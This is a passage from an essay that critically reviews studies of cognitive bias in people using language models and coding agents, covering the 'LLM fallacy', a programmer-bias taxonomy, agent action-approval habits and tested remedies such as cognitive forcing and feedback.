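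Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. A week later, everyone took a test without AI and then guessed their own score. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 adults practise fractions, some with an AI assistant that gave full answers on request. Participants then predicted how many of six test questions they would get right on their own. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues studied people playing the end of a game of Othello. In the first round, 111 players had an AI assistant and 100 did not. All then played two rounds alone and rated their success.

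| Judgment about unaided work | With AI earlier | Without AI earlier | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test score, a week later | 37.2% | 37.8% | 51.2% on average, about 4 points higher with AI |
| Prediction for six fraction questions | 0.53 too low | 0.93 too low | No clear difference in scores |
| Success at Othello, from 1 to 7 | 2.95 | 2.51 | No clear difference in play |

The first two experiments found no sign of the LLM fallacy. The students underestimated their scores whether or not they had used AI, and those who had used it did not feel more skilled while studying. The people who practised fractions also underestimated themselves, somewhat less so if they had used AI, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. However, these participants had the advantage over most users of seeing the correct solution after every practice problem and knowing that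 the test would be without AI.

Students who had used AI also estimated its effect on their scores more accurately than students who had not. Users thought it had raised their scores by 3.0 percentage points, close to the researchers' estimate of 3.9. Non-users thought it would have added 25.5 points. If using AI made people lose track of who did the work, the users should have been less accurate.

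The Othello result is the best evidence for the LLM fallacy. In the first round, the assisted players averaged 27.3 discs and the others 21.5. When everyone played without assistance, the previously assisted players did no better than the others but felt more successful. However, the success rating was one item on a workload questionnaire, none of the other items showed a significant difference, and both groups rated themselves low. Players may also feel that they did well in two games without believing that they have become good at Othello.

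Some players changed their minds quickly. One asked the assistant "where?!" and then "now?" four times. This player rated their success at 6 out of 7 after narrowly winning with the assistant's help, and at 1 after playing alone. Li and colleagues chose such cases because they were extreme, so they don't show what is typical.

Someone who defends the idea of an LLM fallacy could object that most of these experiments left little doubt about who had done the work. According to Aalto University, participants in the logic study often pasted in the question and accepted the first answer. Among the undergraduates who used AI, only 9% had it do the work for them, while 61% mainly used it to explain things. In the Othello study, players had to send at least five messages and made every move themselves. Authorship was probably less clear there, and it is the only one of the four experiments in which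 people thought more highly of their unaided work after using AI. The proposed mechanism predicts this, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that the result is only weak evidence for it.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) provides some further support. The study compared an ordinary chatbot with three designs meant to make people think harder, such as one that gave guided hints. The 85 participants felt that they understood a lot after using the ordinary chatbot, but they learned least from it. Because the study compared only AI designs, we can't infer from it whether people would have judged their understanding better after reading a textbook.

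### Which older bias predicts the LLM fallacy

Overconfidence explains only part of this misjudgment. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning in which the lowest-scoring quarter of students, working without a language model, placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. The people who took the law school questions also seem to have overestimated their unaided score by about two questions before they used ChatGPT. If using a language model adds a separate bias, people should overestimate themselves by more than they do without one.

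Weak performers normally overestimate themselves more than strong ones do, but when Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from people using ChatGPT, they found no such difference. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) attributes this to a gap between output and competence, since a novice can now produce work that looks like an expert's. But participants were estimating the scores they got with ChatGPT's help. In the raw averages, the lowest scorers still overestimated by about 4.5 questions and the highest by 1.7. Some of that difference would appear even if everyone were equally good at judging themselves, because the lowest group includes people who were just unlucky.

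The illusion of explanatory depth fits better. People think they know how a zip or a bicycle works, but, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, their confidence collapses when they have to explain it. This bias covers people who feel they understand an app because they have read the model's account of it. One remedy is to ask them for an explanation. Fernandes suggests nearly the same for AI, that the system could ask users to explain their reasoning.

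The nearest match is the tendency to mistake what one has looked up for what one knows. This differs from the Google effect, which is about forgetting. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that relying on external systems can inflate people's sense of what they know and lead them to credit themselves with information that came from outside. The main causes in Kim, Yu and Yi's account would also apply to a search engine. Finding an answer takes little effort, and after a while it is hard to say which parts one already knew. By 2005, fluency was also known to cause overconfidence.

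A search engine mostly supplies information, while a language model supplies finished work, so a model could inflate people's belief in their skill as well as their knowledge, and by more than a search engine does. That would be a reason for a separate entry in bias taxonomies, but none of these experiments gave people the same help from a model, a search engine and another person, so we don't know whether the size of the effect differs.

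Clear authorship should matter most as a remedy if the LLM fallacy has a cause of its own. Maier and colleagues tested something similar by showing some participants, after each practice problem, a short description of how much of the work the assistant had done. This group asked for full answers less often and did better on the test, but their predictions of their own scores were not significantly more accurate. The result is weak evidence about the fallacy, however, because these participants were already underestimating themselves.

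On present evidence, the LLM fallacy is not a new bias. Older research on outside help predicts its direction and suggests the same kinds of remedy, and nobody has shown that its size is different. Kim, Yu and Yi nearly concede this by calling it a "specific instantiation of a broader cognitive bias" and citing a 2021 paper by Fisher and Oppenheimer on how outside assistance leads to overconfidence. The evidence for the LLM fallacy is also weaker than the evidence for the projection of human difficulty, which appeared clearly in a large experiment with a firm standard. Only the Othello study found that people thought more highly of their unaided work after using AI; the experiments with law school questions, essays and fractions did not.

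## Whether the new categories explain more and point to better remedies

An old bias can still belong in a new taxonomy for programmers if the taxonomy explains more of their errors or helps to prevent them. Zhou and colleagues labelled the same 2,013 actions under both schemes, so it is fairly easy to check whether the new one explains more.

| Actions | Biased, ten older categories | Biased, fifteen new categories | Gain |
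|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a model (808) | 434 (53.7%) | 456 (56.4%) | 22 |
| Not involving a model (1,205) | 515 (42.7%) | 527 (43.7%) | 12 |
| All (2,013) | 949 (47.1%) | 983 (48.8%) | 34 |

A gain of 34 actions is small for a list that grew from 28 biases to 90. A longer list would probably cover a few more actions even if none of the added biases were related to language models. The 34 is also a net figure, so if the new scheme removed labels from some actions, it added them to more than 34 others.

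The gains are slightly larger for work with a model. The gap between model-related and other actions widened from 11.0 to 12.7 percentage points. But model-related actions are still a minority of the biased ones, at 456 of 983 (46.4%). The abstract incorrectly gives this share as 56.4%.

### Predicting reversals

Zhou and colleagues turned to new categories because the old ones no longer predicted which actions programmers would reverse, so the new ones should predict this better. They report that programmers reversed 29.8% of the biased model-related actions, and the other figures come from subtraction.

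| Model-related actions | Reversed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a new label | 136 | 456 | 29.8% |
| Without one | 102 | 352 | 29.0% |
| All | 238 | 808 | 29.5% |

Whether an action has one of the new labels therefore barely predicts whether the programmer later undid it. If such weak prediction was a good reason to doubt the old categories, it is an equally good reason to doubt the new ones.

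The new labels also don't explain why programmers reversed model-related actions more often than others (29.5% against 22.2%). If bias were the reason, they should have reversed unbiased model-related actions about as rarely as actions without a model, but they reversed 29.0% of them. A simpler explanation is that discarding drafts is a normal part of working with a model. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers ended up keeping 52% of AI suggestions.

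A defender of the taxonomy can fairly reply that lumping fifteen categories together hides the useful ones. Among the eight categories with more than 30 model-related actions, reversal rates do vary, from 43.4% for Fixation to about 22% for Suggester Preference. But both of the significant links to reversal that Zhou and colleagues report, for Familiarity Preference and Fixation, have problems.

The result for Familiarity Preference looks like a mistake. Programmers reversed 25 of the 89 model-related actions with this label (28.1%) and 213 of the other 719 (29.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The published test has a sample size of 505, the number of reversed actions in the whole study. So it may have tested something else, such as whether this label was more common among reversed actions that involved a model than among those that did not.

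The counts show a link for Fixation, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 0.75% of the time. But the team observed 13 categories, and testing each at the usual 5% threshold would give about a 49% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The usual correction divides 5% by 13, which lowers the threshold to about 0.38%, and Fixation's 0.75% is above that.

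### Fourteen people and 2,013 actions

The tests also treat every action as a separate piece of evidence, although fourteen people supplied all of them and one person's actions tend to resemble one another. A common approximation for how much this inflates the variance of a comparison is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*₁*ρ*₂,

where *m* is the number of actions per person, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ measure, from 0 to 1, how alike one person's actions are on the two things compared. For Fixation and reversal, *m* is about 58. If both *ρ*s are 0.2, which is only a guess, the factor is about 3.3. The test statistic then falls from 7.15 to 2.2, a value that chance would produce about 14% of the time. The finding that model-related actions carry labels more often than others is sturdier. Its statistic starts at 30.72, and with the same guess it would still pass the 5% threshold.

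The evidence may be even more concentrated than this. Zhou and colleagues report that the two people with the heaviest development work averaged 112 biased interactions with the model. Together they supplied about a third of the labels on model-related actions if that figure counts labels, or about half of the biased model-related actions if it counts actions. A single episode can also yield several data points. Each time the programmer with the wrong file path reran her code in a new cell, she may have added another fixated action that she later discarded.

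Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, faced the same problem in an experiment with a coding agent and handled it better. One comparison gave a p-value of 0.023 when they counted every task as independent and 0.046 when they compared participants, and they relied on the second figure.

### Who decides that an action is biased

Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the two researchers who labelled the actions agreed before settling on labels through discussion, so readers cannot tell how hard the labelling was. On Dissanayake's team, a second coder independently labelled a sample of what participants did, and the two coders agreed 75% of the time. That team was classifying visible steps, such as asking for a test, which should be easier than classifying the thinking behind them.

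Research on doctors gives more reason to doubt that people can identify biases reliably. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to identify the cognitive biases in eight written cases. The physicians could not agree on which biases were present. They also found twice as many when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, so knowing the outcome affected how they judged the reasoning.

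Hindsight could also have influenced Zhou's team, because the researchers coding the recordings noted both the bias behind an action and whether the programmer later reversed it. This should make biases and reversals look more closely linked than they are, so the missing link between them is more striking and the result for Fixation is less secure. A coder usually needs to know that an assumption was wrong before calling someone fixated on it, and often learns this from what happened next. Hindsight could also account for some of the very strong link that the 2020 field study found between bias and reversal.

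The share of biased actions also depends heavily on how strict the rule for counting them is. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) describes a check of real prompts from developers that counted only explicit phrases likely to steer judgment. Such phrases appeared in 97 of 5,269 coding prompts, or 1.84%. This is a deliberate lower bound, since people can be biased without typing such a phrase. Still, the range from 1.84% to 56.4% leaves a lot of room for judgment, and there is no outside standard of error to narrow it.

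Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their sample restricts how far the results generalise, that side projects may lack the complexity of commercial software, and that only longer studies can show lasting effects. They respond that the sample is similar in size to those of recent studies, and that people worked on their own projects, so unfamiliar code did not distort their behaviour. They also recruited professionals until no new patterns of behaviour appeared. This is a reasonable defence of a study meant to describe how biases look in practice. The episodes are informative regardless of the test results, but the percentages need more support.

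### When an agent does the work

The fourteen programmers used chat windows and autocompletion, so none of the study's nine kinds of action resembles approving a command before an agent runs it. Two teams studied work with agents in 2026, but neither used the old or the new taxonomy.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily. They asked how often the developers approve seven kinds of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference well within chance. Developers who review code carefully can evidently still be careless about approving actions,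 which a chat session could not have revealed.

It is less clear that developers are making a mistake. Approving a harmless request without reading it saves time. The share who often approved requests without close review was highest for internet access and outside services (36%) and lowest for secret files (21%), which suggests that developers take some account of risk. The figures are also self-reported, with no record of what went wrong as a result.

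Unlike the other studies, the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues has an independent standard of error. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of the 71 planted defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

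Automation bias seems an obvious name for this, but most participants did check. The table shows how far they got.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
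| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Someone who never thinks of that test needs different help from someone who runs it and misreads the answer, yet Suggester Preference could cover both. For this kind of error, knowing where checking failed is more informative than naming a bias. However, the counts depend on the defects chosen, because the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

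The experiment also shows a problem with treating reversals as a sign of poor decisions. Participants who caught a defect had to change the agent's code, while those who missed it left the code as it was. Measuring errors by reversed actions would therefore count the successes as errors and miss the failures.

### What developers suggested

Zhou and colleagues asked the 22 developers in their survey how to reduce each bias, and sorted the suggested practices into 18 kinds across four stages of work:

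- **Before prompting:** clarify requirements, break the task down, write tests first and treat the model as a limited tool.
- **While prompting:** give precise context and ask the model to explain its suggestions.
- **While evaluating an answer:** read the code line by line, add it in small pieces, and compare it with alternatives or outside sources.
- **After adopting code:** rerun tests, document the changes and keep a way to go back.

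These 18 practices are mostly ordinary good habits. The team's own table, which matches each practice to the categories it should help with, is evidence against the need for fine distinctions, because no practice is matched to only one category. Peer support, which includes code review, is matched to all 15, and working in small steps is matched to 13.

The matches can also omit obvious remedies. For Generalization, they include staying open to suggestions that one rejected earlier, which would suit the programmer who gave up on models for debugging. But they don't include comparing answers from several models, which is the most direct way to find out whether one model's failure is typical.

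Developers also wanted changes to the models. They thought having a model explain its reasoning would reduce seven of the fifteen biases, more than any other change to the models. Experiments on AI advice give this only weak support. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance on AI and might increase it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five later studies with 731 people, in which explanations helped only when they made checking an answer easier than solving the problem oneself.

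### What happened in tests

The main alternative to giving people more explanation is cognitive forcing, which makes them think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* found, in an experiment with 199 people, that three cognitive forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that people also became less likely to follow correct advice.

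This second effect can easily outweigh the first. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a forced pause cuts people's acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40% and of right answers from 95% to 90%. Over 1,000 answers, they reject 20 more wrong ones and 45 more right ones. Even ignoring the time it takes, the pause is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true when the error is a security flaw, but may not be when it is the wrong padding on a text field.

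More recent tests of forcing have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted mistake. Before giving a verdict, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another imagined a key step changing, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

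People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who imagined changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore mainly shows that examining assumptions works better than imagining changes. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, yet only 45 completed the assumptions exercise, compared with 60 in the control group. If less patient people dropped out of the assumptions group, the exercise would look more effective than it is.

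An analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks contradicts the raw figures in two ways. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of a correct verdict were less than half the control group's. People also did worse on the tasks with planted mistakes in the raw figures, but better in the adjusted analysis. Both contradictions would disappear if the outcome was coded backwards in the adjusted analysis, and the assumptions group would then have done better than the control group. We can't tell from the published numbers whether examining assumptions helps.

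Tests of other remedies include the following:

- **Slower acceptance.** In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who rated their trust in an AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision. This reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate.
- **Partial explanations.** *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments from 2025, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Seeing part of an explanation reduced over-reliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, though, partial solutions work less well than complete ones.
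- **Questions from the AI.** In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, though they still tended to follow some of the wrong ones.
- **Forcing in psychiatry.** Three designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, *AI Watchdog* reports.

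None of these four tests involved programming. The closest programming study is a pilot in *Do Not Copy/Paste* (2026), which used Unicode characters to make AI-written code awkward to copy. Participants who met this barrier reported copying less and editing more than the others, and rated their understanding of the code on the first task at 4.00, compared with 2.83 for the others. They also needed more attempts to submit a working answer. The pilot relied largely on self-reports, so it does not show whether they let fewer bugs through. Milder cues may have no effect. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting code that the model had assigned a lower probability did not change what programmers did.

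Feedback on one's own errors looks more promising. Halfway through the experiment with planted defects, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before the feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They made checks of their own on about 91% of the tasks in both halves, so the improvement came from better checks rather than more checks. But everyone got the feedback, so practice may account for some or all of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

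This checking takes time. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their session time verifying the AI's output, so a remedy that adds to this has to prevent a fair number of errors to be worthwhile. It also has to keep working, but researchers have mostly tested such remedies within single sessions, as de Jong (2026) observes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. People may learn to click through a reflective question as they do through a cookie notice.

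### Whether the label changes the remedy

Labels are useful if they lead people to do something different. The student with the CSS was labelled Instant Gratification, and the professional with the dashboard was labelled Suggester Preference. The student already doubted the code, so a warning that it might be wrong would have added nothing new, but the same warning might have made the professional check. A saved copy of the old file would have helped the student most, while a test with known totals would have helped the professional most. The distinction therefore suggests different priorities, but a programmer who routinely saves versions and runs tests gets both benefits without having to identify the bias.

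A few remedies are specific to a category. Developers surveyed by Zhou and colleagues suggested that a model could ask for clarification when someone keeps returning with the same problem, which is aimed at Fixation. For over-optimistic plans, the team points to management research on comparing a plan with how similar projects turned out. In such cases a label helps people find an existing remedy, but the name of the original bias would work just as well as a new category. Nobody has tested whether programmers do better with a remedy matched to their bias than with a general one.

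Teaching people the labels may not reduce their errors. Norman (2016) concludes from research on diagnostic errors that training doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their mistakes, while reorganising their medical knowledge brings small but consistent benefits. Knowledge may also help in programming. In the experiment with hidden defects, beginners in Python fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people delegated work to agents made no measurable difference.

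General awareness of the dangers does not seem to be enough either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who give agents more freedom may come across more problems, which is probably a better explanation than knowledge making them careless. However, the difference persisted after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

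Reading generated code carefully did go with fewer problems. In a survey of 116 people described in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), those who read the code more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53). Only a quarter of respondents read every line before running it. Wu and colleagues likewise found that developers who inspected an agent's changes to the code approved four risky kinds of action less freely. Neither survey can show that this habit caused the difference, but reading the changes is useful advice whichever bias might lead someone to skip it.

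Whether people rely on an AI too much or too little matters more to the choice of remedy than the exact category of their error. Nearly all of these tests tried to make people accept less from an AI. That suits Suggester Preference and Instant Gratification, but it could make matters worse for the programmer who stopped using models for debugging after one failure, or the one who dismissed a correct answer because an earlier one had been wrong, since both needed a reason to try again. *Adjust for Trust* is unusual in testing remedies for both too much and too little trust. Decisions improved when people saw arguments for or against the AI's advice depending on how much they trusted it, but showing distrustful people a message that the AI was "thinking" had no effect.

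The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. It offers this as a remedy for automation bias, but it may also be the most relevant suggestion for someone who judges too much from one failure. A record of which kinds of bug a model usually fixes, for example, would correct excessive distrust as well as excessive trust.
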